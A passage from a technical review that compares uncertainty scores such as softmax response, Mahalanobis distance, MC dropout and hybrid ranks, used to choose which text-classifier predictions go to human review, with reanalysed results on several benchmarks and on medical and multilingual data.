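Vazhentsev and colleagues also calculated the combined accuracy on MRPC when ELECTRA labels most sentence pairs and people label the least certain ones, assuming the people are always right. Before any review, accuracy is 88.4%, with about 47 of the 408 labels wrong. The error counts below are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Score | Accuracy after reviewing 20% | Errors left | Accuracy after reviewing 40% | Errors left |
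|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR | 94.7% | 22 | 96.8% | 13 |
| Normalised MD, metric regularisation | 95.2% | 20 | 98.5% | 6 |
| Ensemble, SMP | 95.6% | 18 | 98.2% | 7 |
| MC dropout, PV, confident-error penalty | 96.0% | 16 | not given | not given |

People who review 82 randomly chosen pairs find about nine errors. If they choose the pairs by SR, the simplest score, they find about 26, and with MC dropout, the best, they find about 31. Switching from random choice to SR thus improves the count by more than three times as much as switching from SR to MC dropout. The five extra errors may still justify MC dropout's 20 passes if missing an error has serious consequences. A team that reviews 40% of its cases gains more from replacing SR, because normalised MD then leaves half as many errors.

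The 96.0% figure comes from MC dropout on the classifier with the confident-error penalty, although the paper's text mentions only MC dropout. The figure therefore reflects both a different score and a different classifier.

### How firm the ranking is

SR's last place is not due to chance variation between seeds. Normalised MD leads SR by 2.7 to 4.6 standard errors of the difference in all six columns. The one-standard-deviation ranges over the six seeds often overlap. On MRPC with ELECTRA, for example, SR's AURC is 22.3 ± 8.1 and normalised MD's is 13.4 ± 1.3. But overlap is a strict test for averages over six runs, because their standard errors are only about 0.4 times the standard deviations.

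The order of the leaders is much less certain. On MRPC and SST-2, the ensemble and normalised MD are never more than 1.3 standard errors apart. On CoLA with DeBERTa, normalised MD is clearly ahead (52.5 ± 1.4 against 58.0 ± 0.9). These calculations leave out the uncertainty from the test texts, which were the same for all six seeds. At 20% review, the ensemble and normalised MD differ by two errors among 408 sentence pairs, a gap that could easily reverse on another sample.

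Picking the best variant for each dataset makes the methods look slightly better than they are. The paper's largest improvement, 46% on MRPC, came from normalised MD with metric regularisation, the best of three ways to train it. Without a penalty, the improvement was 40%. MC dropout had nine variants, combining three ways of training with three scores. These choices used test results, which a developer doesn't have in advance, and they changed with the dataset and model. For normalised MD with ELECTRA, the best option was metric regularisation on MRPC, no penalty on SST-2 and the confident-error penalty on CoLA. Only the choice for CoLA was the same with DeBERTa.

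Vazhentsev and colleagues tuned normalised MD for a low AURC on held-out data, but left MC dropout and the ensemble at fixed settings. They trained each ensemble member on only 90% of the data, which may have weakened the members a little.

Retraining also makes AURC harder to compare, because AURC reflects both the accuracy of the labels and the quality of the ranking, and the paper has no table of test accuracy for each variant. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) found that language models trained to abstain owed most of their apparent advantage to better answers, and cites a similar finding for classifiers by Feng and colleagues. The comparison between SR and plain MD is the safest one here, and better evidence for distances than any figure that involves a retrained classifier, because both scores can use the same ordinary network and the same labels.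 MD's AURC is lower than SR's by 39%, 27% and 16% with ELECTRA and by 25%, 30% and 14% with DeBERTa.

### What other comparisons found

Gu and Hopkins (2023) ran the closest later test of MC dropout in *On the Evaluation of Neural Selective Prediction Methods for Natural Language Processing*. They fine-tuned BERT with ten seeds on each of six tasks, including MRPC, SST-2 and CoLA, using half of each training set for training and the other half for tuning. Their main measure, refinement, is the same as AUROC apart from ties.

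With 30 passes, MC dropout beat SR in an estimated 62 to 85% of trials, whether it used the mean or the variance of the passes. This supports the 2022 result but makes it look less dependable, because SR still won a sizeable minority of the training runs. The estimate doesn't measure the size of the wins, and its interval was calculated as if the 60 trials were independent, although each group of ten shares a test set.

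Gu and Hopkins found no clear benefit from the confident-error penalty. It did better with batches of 16 examples than with batches of eight, and they suspect it needs at least 32, because larger batches contain more pairs to compare. Support for this explanation from the 2022 settings is mixed. With ELECTRA, the penalty helped on SST-2 with batches of 64 and hurt results on CoLA with batches of four. With DeBERTa, it helped slightly on SST-2 with batches of four and hurt results on CoLA with batches of 16.

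Xin and colleagues had reported the opposite result for MC dropout. They measured the variance of the predicted label's probability over ten passes at a dropout rate of 0.01. These are their AURC sums on MRPC's 408 validation pairs (ALBERT is a smaller variant of BERT that reuses weights across layers).

| Base model | SR | MC dropout | SR with confident-error penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, base size | 33.8 | 38.3 | 31.2 |
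| BERT, large size | 27.0 | 35.9 | 20.6 |
| ALBERT | 16.0 | 43.9 | 13.2 |

MC dropout also did worse than SR in almost every comparison on two larger datasets. Higher dropout rates made it worse, and it needed at least 20 passes to come close to SR. The small number of passes is therefore only part of the explanation, because Vazhentsev and colleagues got a large gain with 20.

Training length may also explain part of the difference. MC dropout lost in the tests by Xin and colleagues, who mostly kept the standard settings of a popular software library, whose training script runs for three epochs by default. It usually won in Gu and Hopkins's tests, which used six epochs, and won by a wide margin with the ELECTRA classifier for MRPC, which trained for 12. If long training makes softmax probabilities worse at ranking predictions, the other scores have more room to improve on them. But the base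 models also differed, and nobody has tested this explanation directly. It is also consistent with SR scoring 16.0 with ALBERT and 22.3 with ELECTRA on the same 408 pairs.

Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022) tested BERT on 17 datasets in *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks* and found that the benefit of MC dropout depended on the task. It was the best method for recognising duplicate or paraphrased sentences, a group of tasks that includes MRPC. On inference tasks, where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, it lowered AURC by only 0.28 points on average. No method beat SR both consistently and by a considerable margin.

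On one inference dataset, the largest gain came from taking the predicted label into account. The classifier was right on 94% of the pairs it labelled as implied and 91% of those it labelled as contradictory, but on only 76% of those it labelled neutral. Varshney and colleagues trained a small second model on held-out predictions, with the predicted label among its inputs, and it learned to give neutral predictions lower confidence. Developers can check for such differences on held-out texts before running extra passes through the classifier.

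None of these three comparisons includes an ensemble of separately trained classifiers or MD. Gu and Hopkins tested another distance score, which divides the distance to the nearest training texts with a different label by the distance to those with the predicted label. It was the weakest candidate on MRPC and SST-2. However, they used only 800 training texts for speed and didn't scale the distances by a covariance matrix, so the result is weak evidence about MD. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) found ensembles best overall for BERT on SST-2, using about three times the resources of one model. It measured accuracy, calibration and the detection of texts from other sources, but not how well the scores rank errors.

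### A score from attention patterns

Kostenok, Cherniavskii and Zaytsev (2023), in *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformers' Predictions via Topological Analysis of the Attention Matrices*, compared MD with SR and MC dropout, and added a score based on BERT's attention weights. Each of BERT's 12 layers has 12 attention heads, so every text produces 144 matrices of attention weights. The method treats each matrix as a network of tokens, with the weights as the strengths of the links between them. It removes the links below a threshold, raises the threshold step by step and records when separate groups and loops of tokens appear and disappear. It also compares the networks of two heads in the same way.

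A small additional neural network turns some of these measurements into a confidence *s* between 0 and 1. The training examples don't include correct values of *s*, so Kostenok and colleagues train this network indirectly. They replace *p*, the probability the classifier gives the true label, with *s* × *p* + (1 − *s*) and add a penalty of −λ log *s* to the loss. Lowering *s* moves the adjusted probability closer to 1 but increases the penalty. With λ = 0.5, lowering *s* from 1 to 0.5 cuts the total loss from 2.30 to 0.94 for a wrong prediction with *p* = 0.1, but raises it from 0.05 to 0.37 for a right one with *p* = 0.95. The network therefore learns to lower *s* when the classifier is likely to be wrong.

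The CoLA results are areas between two lines on a plot of accuracy against the share of predictions withheld. One is the accuracy curve, and the other is a flat line at the accuracy with nothing withheld. Higher is better. Dividing this area by the area for a perfect ranking gives approximately the normalised AURC.

| Score | Area | Share of the perfect value |
|---|---|---|
| SR | 0.068 | 0.55 |
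| MC dropout | 0.071 | 0.57 |
| MD | 0.083 | 0.67 |
| Topological, single heads | 0.087 | 0.70 |
| Topological, with pairs of heads | 0.098 | 0.79 |
| Perfect ranking | 0.124 | 1 |

MD beat SR and MC dropout here and on the paper's three other datasets, which covered Italian grammar, Russian grammar and the detection of machine-written text. This supports the 2022 finding with a different base model, although Kostenok and colleagues took their code for MD and MC dropout from Vazhentsev and colleagues.

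There is less evidence for the topological score itself. The classifier got about 79 of the 527 test sentences wrong, and the paper doesn't report how much the results vary between training runs. The lead over MD depends mostly on the pairs of heads, and most pairs helped very little. For English, the area ranged from 0.085 to 0.096 depending on the pair. If the choice of pairs relied on the test sentences, the final 0.098 is too high. Unlike MD, the method also needs a second network and a fairly complex computation for every text.

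## Ambiguous labels and hybrid scores

On the three standard English tasks, the Mahalanobis distance (MD) ranked errors better than softmax response (SR) with both base models. But on texts that people label inconsistently, SR sometimes beats every density-based score by a wide margin. In 2023, Vazhentsev and colleagues documented such cases and proposed hybrid uncertainty quantification (HUQ), which combines the two types of score.

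They fine-tuned ELECTRA and BERT with five random seeds on eight datasets. Five concern toxicity: ParaDetox and Jigsaw (toxic or neutral comments), ToxiGen (machine-written statements, with most of the toxic ones only implicitly hateful), ImplicitHate (neutral, implicitly hateful or explicitly hateful posts) and Twitter (hateful, offensive or neutral tweets). The Twitter test set contains only tweets on which annotators strongly disagreed. The other three datasets are 20 Newsgroups, SST-5 (film reviews rated on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive) and Amazon reviews of sports and outdoor products, rated on a similar scale.

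The table gives AURC for ELECTRA as a sum of selective risks, so values are comparable only within a row. DDU and RDE are the density-based scores that use a separate covariance matrix for each class.

| Dataset | SR | MD | DDU | RDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox | 27.2 | 11.8 | 15.3 | 9.0 |
| ToxiGen | 71.0 | 66.2 | 76.3 | 63.2 |
| Jigsaw | 112 | 101 | 171 | 93 |
| Twitter | 887 | 913 | 915 | 1,066 |
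| ImplicitHate | 380 | 386 | 386 | 392 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 433 | 436 | 398 | 432 |
| SST-5 | 446 | 459 | 448 | 451 |
| Amazon | 3,529 | 4,693 | 4,711 | 5,759 |

RDE has the best result on ParaDetox, where its AURC is a third of SR's, and the worst on Amazon, where its AURC is 63% higher than SR's. Both gaps are many times larger than the variation between seeds, and the same reversal occurs with BERT (SR 21.8 and RDE 8.6 on ParaDetox, SR 4,050 and RDE 6,299 on Amazon). On ImplicitHate, the AURCs of all four scores are well within one standard deviation of each other.

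RDE still carries some information on Amazon. The test set has about 29,600 reviews, and ELECTRA's accuracy on held-out training data was 73.6%. If the model's test accuracy was similar, normalised AURC is about 0.64 for SR, 0.47 for MD and 0.31 for RDE.

A plausible reason for the reversal is that most errors on Amazon are between neighbouring ratings. A customer who writes "good tent, zips a bit stiff" might give four stars or five. The text is ordinary for the dataset, so its distance from the training data should be small, while the softmax probabilities are split between the two ratings. The accuracy figures roughly fit this account. MD did best relative to SR on ParaDetox and Jigsaw, where held-out accuracy was about 97%, and did worse than SR on the three datasets where accuracy was below 75%. When accuracy is low despite many training texts, a large share of the errors probably comes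 from labels that no classifier could predict.

A dataset's subject is a poor guide to which score will work best. All five toxicity datasets are supposed to be ambiguous, yet density-based scores were clearly better on ParaDetox. On Jigsaw, the better score depended on the base model: MD did better with ELECTRA (101 against 112 for SR), and SR did better with BERT (73 against 94 for MD). SR may also have been at a slight disadvantage throughout, because all the classifiers used spectral normalisation to help the distance-based scores.

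### An ensemble and a learned rejection rule

Vazhentsev and colleagues also tested ensembles of five classifiers. The ensemble was the only method that clearly beat SR on ImplicitHate and Amazon, but hybrid scores beat the ensemble on ParaDetox, 20 Newsgroups and SST-5. The ensemble took five times as long as a single classifier. Adding MD or a hybrid score to one classifier took 3 to 7% longer on seven datasets and 19% longer on 20 Newsgroups, which requires measuring distances to 20 class centres.

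SelectiveNet, which Geifman and El-Yaniv proposed in 2019 for images, has a second output that learns to accept or reject each input. Training minimises selective risk at one coverage fixed in advance, so a developer who wants to compare five coverages has to train five networks. Vazhentsev and colleagues did this with ELECTRA on three of the datasets. Their selective risks are evidently counts of errors among the accepted texts.

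| Dataset and coverage | SR, ordinary classifier | SelectiveNet's own score | SR, SelectiveNet classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox, 90% | 23 | 44 | 33 |
| ToxiGen, 90% | 115 | 159 | 139 |
| 20 Newsgroups, 95% | 1,013 | 1,175 | 1,070 |

SelectiveNet did worse than the ordinary classifier's SR at every coverage from 70 to 95% on all three datasets. Even SR worked less well on the SelectiveNet classifier (last column), which suggests that the special training harmed the classifier itself. On 20 Newsgroups, some training runs at 85 and 90% coverage failed almost completely, so better settings might narrow the gap, but these results give no evidence that they would close it.

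### How the hybrid works

HUQ uses SR to find errors near the boundary between labels and a density-based score to find errors far from the training data. The two scores have different units, so HUQ replaces each with a rank. With MD as the density-based score, the procedure is:

1. Compute SR and MD for the new text and for a reference set of texts.
2. Rank the new text on each score by counting the reference texts with a lower value.
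3. Call the text familiar if its MD is below a low threshold, δ_min. Call a familiar text ambiguous if its SR is above a high threshold, δ_max, and clear otherwise.
4. Give each type of text its own score:

| Type of text | Hybrid score |
|---|---|
| Familiar and clear | Rank of SR among the familiar texts only |
| Familiar and ambiguous | Rank of SR among all texts |
| Unfamiliar | (1 − α) × rank of MD + α × rank of SR, both among all texts |

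The first rule keeps clear texts at the low-uncertainty end, because a rank among 100 familiar texts can't exceed 100. The third rule keeps some weight on SR because a classifier can generalise, which makes its probabilities somewhat informative even for unfamiliar texts.

The forum's classifier confidently calls the friendly greeting "How you dey, my guy?" toxic. Suppose the reference set has 1,000 comments, 100 of them familiar, and α is 0.5. The greeting's MD exceeds that of 980 comments, but its SR exceeds that of only 150. Because the greeting is unfamiliar, its hybrid score is 0.5 × 980 + 0.5 × 150 = 565.

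That is much higher than its SR rank but not high enough for review on a forum that checks 10% of its comments. If the two ranks were unrelated, a comment would need a score of about 780 to be in the top tenth. With an SR rank of 150, the greeting could not reach 600 even if it were the most distant comment. An average of ranks favours texts that are fairly uncertain on both scores over texts that are extreme on one. A smaller α would raise the greeting's score (to 814 at α = 0.2) but lower the scores of ambiguous comments close to the training data.

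The same averaging also cancels false alarms. Vazhentsev and colleagues give the example of the ParaDetox comment "He was really scared", which ELECTRA correctly labelled neutral. Its MD was higher than that of 62% of the test comments, but its SR was higher than that of only 1%, and its hybrid score was higher than that of 25%.

The second rule applied to a Jigsaw comment that calls its target a moron. The comment was close to the training data, but its SR score was higher than those of 93% of the other comments, so HUQ followed SR. ELECTRA predicted "toxic" and the test label was "neutral", which the paper counts as an error that SR and HUQ correctly flagged. But the comment is an obvious insult, so the label was probably wrong.

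The score jumps at the boundary between the first two rules. Suppose δ_max corresponds to an SR rank of 950. A familiar comment with an SR rank of 960 gets a score of 960, while one with a rank of 940 counts as clear and gets at most 100. In practice, this jump affects few texts. The search lets at most a fifth of the training texts count as familiar, and in the ELECTRA runs plotted for ParaDetox, SST-5 and Amazon, the best share was zero. When that share is zero, HUQ is a weighted average of two ranks. Vazhentsev and colleagues also found that α matters more than either threshold.

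For each trained model, they choose the combination of all three values that has the lowest AURC on a fifth of the training set. In the plotted runs, α ranged from 0.3 on Jigsaw to 0.9 on Amazon, so SR got most of the weight where the distances worked badly. The grid has 165 combinations, and when the classifier is accurate, there are few errors to base the choice on. On ParaDetox, that fifth has about 1,600 comments, and ELECTRA probably gets about 45 of them wrong.

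Theory supports combining the two kinds of uncertainty, though not necessarily by rank. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) states that the best score for selective prediction is the input's risk under the given classifier, which equals its aleatoric plus its epistemic uncertainty. These can be added because both are chances of error. But the same MD rank, such as 980, could mean a 60% chance of error on one forum and 5% on another, and the single weight α corrects for this only roughly.

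### Gains and failures

The next table adds the hybrids for ELECTRA. HUQ-MD combines SR with MD, and the other two are named in the same way.

| Dataset | SR | HUQ-MD | HUQ-DDU | HUQ-RDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox | 27.2 | 11.3 | 14.6 | 8.9 |
| ToxiGen | 71.0 | 63.7 | 63.9 | 63.4 |
| Jigsaw | 112 | 95 | 110 | 92 |
| Twitter | 887 | 878 | 870 | 905 |
| ImplicitHate | 380 | 386 | 379 | 381 |
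| 20 Newsgroups | 433 | 383 | 371 | 366 |
| SST-5 | 446 | 434 | 429 | 424 |
| Amazon | 3,529 | 3,551 | 3,514 | 3,533 |

Across both base models, a hybrid beat the better of its two components in 35 of 48 comparisons. Many of these wins were tiny. On ToxiGen with BERT, for instance, HUQ-MD scored 74.3 against 74.5 for its better component, with standard deviations of 2.6 and 4.7.

The largest gain was on 20 Newsgroups, where SR and RDE had almost equal AURCs of 433 and 432 and their hybrid reached 366, a reduction of 15%. The paper reports 18% because it divides the difference by the hybrid's AURC. Combining two scores helps most when they perform equally well but miss different errors. When one score is far better, the hybrid can do little more than match it. On ParaDetox with BERT, HUQ-RDE and RDE have the same result, so the search apparently gave SR no weight.

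The better argument for HUQ is that in the 13 comparisons it didn't win, its AURC was never more than about 2% above that of the better component. A developer who picks RDE for a dataset like Amazon gets an AURC 63% higher than SR's, and one who picks SR for a dataset like ParaDetox gets three times RDE's AURC. Developers could usually detect such a large difference on held-out data without a hybrid, but HUQ makes the choice automatically.

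Using entropy instead of SR as the softmax component made almost no difference. The one clear exception was SST-5 with ELECTRA, where SR was better (434 against 444 in HUQ-MD).

Khallaf and Sharoff tested HUQ-MD independently, as a plain mix of ranks without the sorting into types. On their simple and complex sentences, its normalised AURC beat SR's in Arabic (0.39 against 0.35), English (0.47 against 0.31), French (0.63 against 0.26) and Hindi (0.31 against 0.23). The results varied too much between folds to be conclusive for any single language, but HUQ-MD did better in all four.

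They also report that the hybrid is badly calibrated. This is because its confidence is computed from ranks, which are spread evenly from lowest to highest, so it averages about 0.5 whatever the classifier's accuracy. On the English sentences, accuracy was about 0.89 and the hybrid's average confidence was too low by 0.39. An operator who needs a probability of error has to get it from another method.

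### Does a shift in the data explain the failures?

Vazhentsev and colleagues suggest that HUQ helps little when the test texts differ greatly from the training texts. They argue that most errors then fall on unfamiliar texts, which density-based scores already catch. To measure the shift, they trained a logistic regression on ELECTRA's hidden representations to tell training texts from test texts. A high F1 should mean the two sets are easy to tell apart. The rank correlation between F1 and the gain from HUQ-DDU was −0.8, so the gain tended to be smaller when F1 was higher.

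The Amazon results contradict the explanation. Amazon has the highest F1 of the eight, 0.75, so density-based scores should do especially well there, but they do far worse than SR. The paper's discussion of these results gives the opposite explanation, that most of the errors may come from ambiguity. The chosen α of 0.9 is consistent with this second explanation.

The shift measure also has a flaw, because F1 depends on the sizes of the two sets. Amazon has about 20,700 training reviews after subsampling and 29,600 test reviews. A classifier that labels every review "test" has a precision of about 59% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 0.74, compared with the reported 0.75. The table extends this check to the other datasets, with sizes calculated from the paper's sampling rates. The last column shows how much HUQ-DDU reduces AURC compared with the better of SR and DDU.

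| Dataset | Training texts | Test texts | Reported F1 | F1 from always naming the larger set | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 20,700 | 29,600 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.4% |
| Jigsaw | 16,000 | 16,000 | 0.69 | 0 or 0.67 (equal sizes) | 1.8% |
| ImplicitHate | 2,150 | 2,150 | 0.66 | 0 or 0.67 (equal sizes) | 0.2% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 11,300 | 7,500 | 0.08 | 0 | 6.7% |
| ParaDetox | 7,900 | 3,950 | 0.02 | 0 | 4.4% |
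| ToxiGen | 9,000 | 900 | 0 | 0 | 10.0% |
| SST-5 | 8,500 | 1,100 | 0 | 0 | 3.8% |

All the high values come from datasets whose test set is at least as large as the training set. A logistic regression that learned nothing about the texts could produce almost the same values. The correlation with HUQ's gains may therefore reflect how the datasets were subsampled rather than any shift.

Twitter is missing from the table because the paper doesn't give the size of its test set. Running times suggest that it contains about 7,000 of the 24,800 tweets. If so, a classifier that always guessed the larger set would get an F1 of zero, so the reported 0.35 suggests a real difference between the sets. A difference is expected because the test tweets were chosen for disagreement. Yet SR beats all three density-based scores on Twitter too, again the opposite of what the explanation predicts.

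A fairer test would draw equal numbers of texts from both sets, use training texts held out from fine-tuning, and report AUROC. If the classifier has been fine-tuned on the training texts, the logistic regression may detect that the network has memorised them, which happens even when both sets come from the same source.

A simpler explanation for most of the results is that the hybrid gains most when its two component scores are about equally good, and least when one is much better than the other. The exception is ImplicitHate with ELECTRA, where the component scores are nearly equal but the hybrids gain nothing. Perhaps SR and the distances miss the same posts there, or the labels are too noisy for any score to do better.

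### Medical texts

Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to medicine, where an obvious use is to withhold doubtful diagnoses. They introduced a revised hybrid, HUQ-2, and compared uncertainty methods on four kinds of task: predicting deaths in hospital, choosing a diagnosis after an outpatient visit, assigning medical codes to hospital records, and detecting depression or anxiety from people's writing. Their main measure is AURC, normalised so that higher is better.

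The outpatient task has 363 possible diagnoses and shows the sharpest reversal.

| Score | Normalised AURC |
|---|---|
| MD | −0.06 |
| SR | 0.40 |
| MC dropout, SMP | 0.44 |
| HUQ-RDE | 0.47 |

Mahalanobis distance (MD) ranked the diagnoses slightly worse than chance. Many complaints fit several diagnoses, so a typical visit can be hard to diagnose, but a distance-based score still gives it low uncertainty. The hybrid with robust density estimation (RDE) still came first. The gap between MD and softmax response (SR) is probably real, but all the figures come from a single trained model, so the order of the top two could change with another seed.

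In predicting hospital deaths, hybrid scores did best over the full rejection curve, but MC dropout was slightly ahead over the first half of rejections. A hospital that can review only a few cases would have a small reason to prefer dropout, if it has the computing power for the extra forward passes.

The mental health datasets are too small to rank the scores reliably. On the 224 social media records, for instance, the score that did best at detecting depression may have done so by chance. With so little data, a developer learns more from collecting a few hundred more labelled texts than from comparing more scores.

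### Rejecting single labels

Medical coding differs from the other tasks because each record can have many correct labels. A classifier makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each code, so a record can be mostly right. Suppose a record involves 20 doubtful decisions, each with a 95% chance of being right. If the decisions are independent, about 64% of such records contain at least one error. Withholding the worst 10% of records therefore leaves most of the errors in place and also discards many correct codes.

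Vazhentsev and colleagues therefore also consider withholding individual codes. The software ranks every record-code pair by uncertainty, and a human coder checks only the uncertain pairs. *Reliable Multi-label Classification* (2019) calls this partial abstention, in which the classifier predicts only the parts of the answer it is certain enough about.

*MADE*, a benchmark of medical device reports, has 1,154 labels and an average of nearly nine per report. It tests the rejection of whole reports, measuring prediction quality on the rest by the Jaccard score, which is the number of labels in both the predicted and the true set divided by the number in either. Fine-tuned models with a classification layer achieved a median of 46% of the improvement that a perfect ranking of the reports would bring. Models fine-tuned to write out the labels as text achieved 57%.

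When single labels go to review, classifiers with an output for every label have an advantage because they also give probabilities for the labels they reject, which lets a reviewer look for missing codes too. A language model that lists only the codes it has chosen gives no probability for the rest, and querying it about all 1,154 codes would take a great deal of computation.

The right uncertainty score for a single label depends on how the classifier decides whether to assign it. *MADE* sets a separate threshold for each label to get the best F1, and for a rare label that threshold may be well below 0.5. Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and the label's probability is 0.25. The classifier assigns the label, which has a 75% chance of being wrong, but SR gives an uncertainty of only 0.25 because it subtracts the higher of the two probabilities, 0.75, from one. The score should be one minus the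 label's probability if the label is assigned, and the probability itself if it is rejected.

Labels also depend on each other. *MADE* arranges its labels in three levels, and a report with a specific problem code always has the broader codes above it, so a reviewer who confirms the specific code doesn't need to check the broader ones separately. Counting withheld labels can also overstate the time saved, because a coder who opens a record to check one code usually has to read much of it. Checking ten doubtful codes in one record therefore takes less work than checking one in each of ten records.

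## Domain shift, scarce data and the choice of base model

Most of the comparisons so far used classifiers trained and tested on texts from one source, with a fixed amount of training data. In practice, a forum may add a new language, or a developer may have only a thousand labelled texts. Moving to a new domain or language has sometimes lowered the quality of every uncertainty score about equally, so that the best score stayed the best, and sometimes changed their ranking. There is much less evidence on the effect of scarce data. The base model mainly affects how many errors the classifier makes, although it has sometimes changed the ranking of the scores too.

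### Ten scores in five training languages

Khallaf and Sharoff ran the broadest test of domain shift, using their multilingual BERT, which classifies sentences as simple or complex. The training sentences are graded from A1 to C2, the scale that language schools use. Those up to B1 count as simple and those at C1 or C2 as complex. The training set has only 6,215 sentences, ranging from 965 in Hindi to 1,744 in English. In five-fold cross-validation, each of five classifiers trains on four-fifths of the sentences and labels the remaining fifth.

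They then ran the same classifiers on sentences from Wikipedia and from Vikidia, an encyclopedia for children. This changed the domain for English and French, and both the domain and the language for Catalan, Italian and Spanish. Macro-F1 fell from 0.83 to 0.68.

The table gives the change in macro-F1, in points, after withholding the least certain 10% of predictions. It omits entropy and averaged entropy because, with two labels, they rank sentences in the same order as softmax response (SR) and sampled maximum probability (SMP), respectively.

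| Test sentences | SR | SMP | PV | MD | HUQ-MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic, same domain | 3.4 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| English, same domain | 3.2 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| French, same domain | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Hindi, same domain | 1.9 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Russian, same domain | 3.8 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| English, encyclopedias | 1.1 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
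| French, encyclopedias | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Catalan, encyclopedias | −1.0 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Spanish, encyclopedias | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

Within the training domain, no method is clearly best. Averaged over the five languages, SR, SMP and MD each gain about 3.1 points, and the hybrid gains 3.2. The paper's headline result is that using SR to withhold 10% of predictions raises macro-F1 from 0.81 to 0.85. This matches the Russian figures, but the typical gain is a little smaller.

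On the encyclopedias, the average gain falls to 2.1 points for SMP and to 0.7 or less for SR, MD and the hybrid. In French, SMP gains 1.9 points and SR gains 1.0, a clear difference given standard deviations of about 0.2 over the five classifiers. In Spanish the two are close, and PV is slightly ahead of both.

### Fewer correct labels or a worse ranking

A smaller gain in macro-F1 doesn't prove that a score ranks errors worse, because the classifier itself makes many more errors in the new domain. The paper's other figures allow a check. They give the share of withheld predictions that were wrong. (The appendix describes this as the share of all errors caught, but withholding 1% of predictions can't catch 58% of the errors when nearly a fifth of the labels are wrong.)

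The reported recall implies that the English classifier gets about 11% of its labels wrong in the training domain and about 27% wrong on the encyclopedias. The "progress" columns show how well each score works for choosing which 15% of predictions to withhold, where 0 is a random choice and 1 is a perfect one.

| Score | Same domain, withheld labels that are wrong | Progress | Encyclopedias, withheld labels that are wrong | Progress |
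|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR | 33% | 0.36 | 44% | 0.23 |
| SMP | 32% | 0.35 | 53% | 0.36 |
| PV | 33% | 0.37 | 48% | 0.28 |
| MD | 32% | 0.36 | 37% | 0.14 |
| HUQ-MD | 33% | 0.36 | 40% | 0.18 |
| Local outlier factor | 15% | 0.07 | 28% | 0.01 |

For English, SMP ranks errors about as well in the new domain as in the old one, but its benefit is smaller because the classifier is weaker. SR loses about a third of its ranking quality, MD loses more than half, and the local outlier factor does no better than chance.

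SR did worst in Catalan. Of the 5% of predictions it ranked as least certain, 32% were wrong, below the classifier's overall error rate of about 36%. Moderators reviewing those predictions would probably have found fewer errors than in a random sample of the same size. With SMP, 52% of the least certain 5% were wrong.

The distance-based scores are the least predictable. On Spanish encyclopedia sentences, the local outlier factor was the best score at a 5% rejection rate, with a gain of 1.7 points. On Spanish news sentences, rejecting 5% by the same score lowered macro-F1 by 1.1 points, and using MD lowered it by 1.6. The news set has only 334 sentences, so 5% is about 17 of them, and the exact figures mean little. The results are probably erratic because nearly every sentence in a new language lies far from the training data. Distance then measures how foreign a sentence looks, which may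 have little to do with whether its label is wrong.

### Why one study recommends two different scores

Khallaf and Sharoff call MD the most reliable and consistent choice overall in their discussion, but they favour MC dropout in their conclusions. The two statements are based on different data and measures.

The praise for MD is based only on results in the training domain. The paper converts ten measures to z-scores (distances from the average in standard deviations), reverses the sign where lower is better, and averages them across languages. Three of the ten measure calibration, which hardly matters for choosing which predictions to withhold, and one is the raw AURC, whose reported values look wrong. But MD also does well on measures that depend only on ranking. Its AUROC for separating errors from correct predictions is 0.67 in Arabic, 0.72 in English and 0.75 in Russian, compared with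 0.64, 0.70 and 0.65 for SR and 0.63, 0.65 and 0.64 for SMP.

The preference for MC dropout, scored with SMP or averaged entropy, is based on gains in macro-F1 at rejection rates of 1 to 15%, mainly in new domains and languages. The paper concludes that PV and BALD, which use the same dropout passes, vary too much to be trusted. That seems too harsh for the encyclopedias, where PV beat SR in every language. It seems more justified for Russian and Hindi in the training domain, where PV was behind SMP by 1.8 and 0.7 points.

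MD's lead on AUROC is therefore relevant when incoming texts resemble the training data, but at a 10% rejection rate MD did no better than plain SR. For texts that differ from the training data, only the second set of results is relevant. According to the paper, preliminary experiments with XLM-RoBERTa, another multilingual base model, showed very similar trends.

### Dropout does not always survive a shift

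An earlier and larger test was less favourable to MC dropout. Varshney and colleagues trained BERT on one dataset for each task and tested it on others. For inference, they trained it on one collection of labelled sentence pairs and tested it on two more. MC dropout's gain over SR on inference was small on texts from the training source, at 0.28 points of AURC, and fell to about 0.08 in the new domains. Dropout kept a notable advantage only on question pairs from Quora.

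Varshney and colleagues also used adversarial test sets, which other researchers had built to mislead classifiers that rely on superficial cues. SR outperformed every alternative on these sets. MC dropout raised AURC by about 1.75 points on the paraphrase tasks, more than almost any other method. They attribute this to the poor accuracy of the individual passes. Averaging does not correct a mistake that most passes share. In more recent tests by Hossain and colleagues, MC dropout beat SR on only one of four test sets from other sources.

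Two differences could explain why dropout helped so much more with simple and complex sentences. Khallaf and Sharoff trained with a dropout rate of 0.3, three times the usual rate, so their passes probably differed more from one another. They also had about 5,000 training sentences per classifier, whereas MNLI, one of the inference datasets, has 392,702 training pairs. Randomness in training affects a classifier more when it has little data, and averaging may remove some of that noise. Nobody has separated these two explanations, and the tasks also differ.

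### More data, worse estimates

Ulmer and colleagues varied the amount of training data directly. They trained on random subsets of three datasets, chosen to preserve the mix of labels and sentence lengths:

- English voice commands, where the classifier names the user's intent: 10,000, 12,500 or 15,000 commands
- Danish news, where it marks names of people, places and so on: 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 sentences
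- Finnish texts, where it gives every word its part of speech: 5,000, 7,500 or 10,000 sentences

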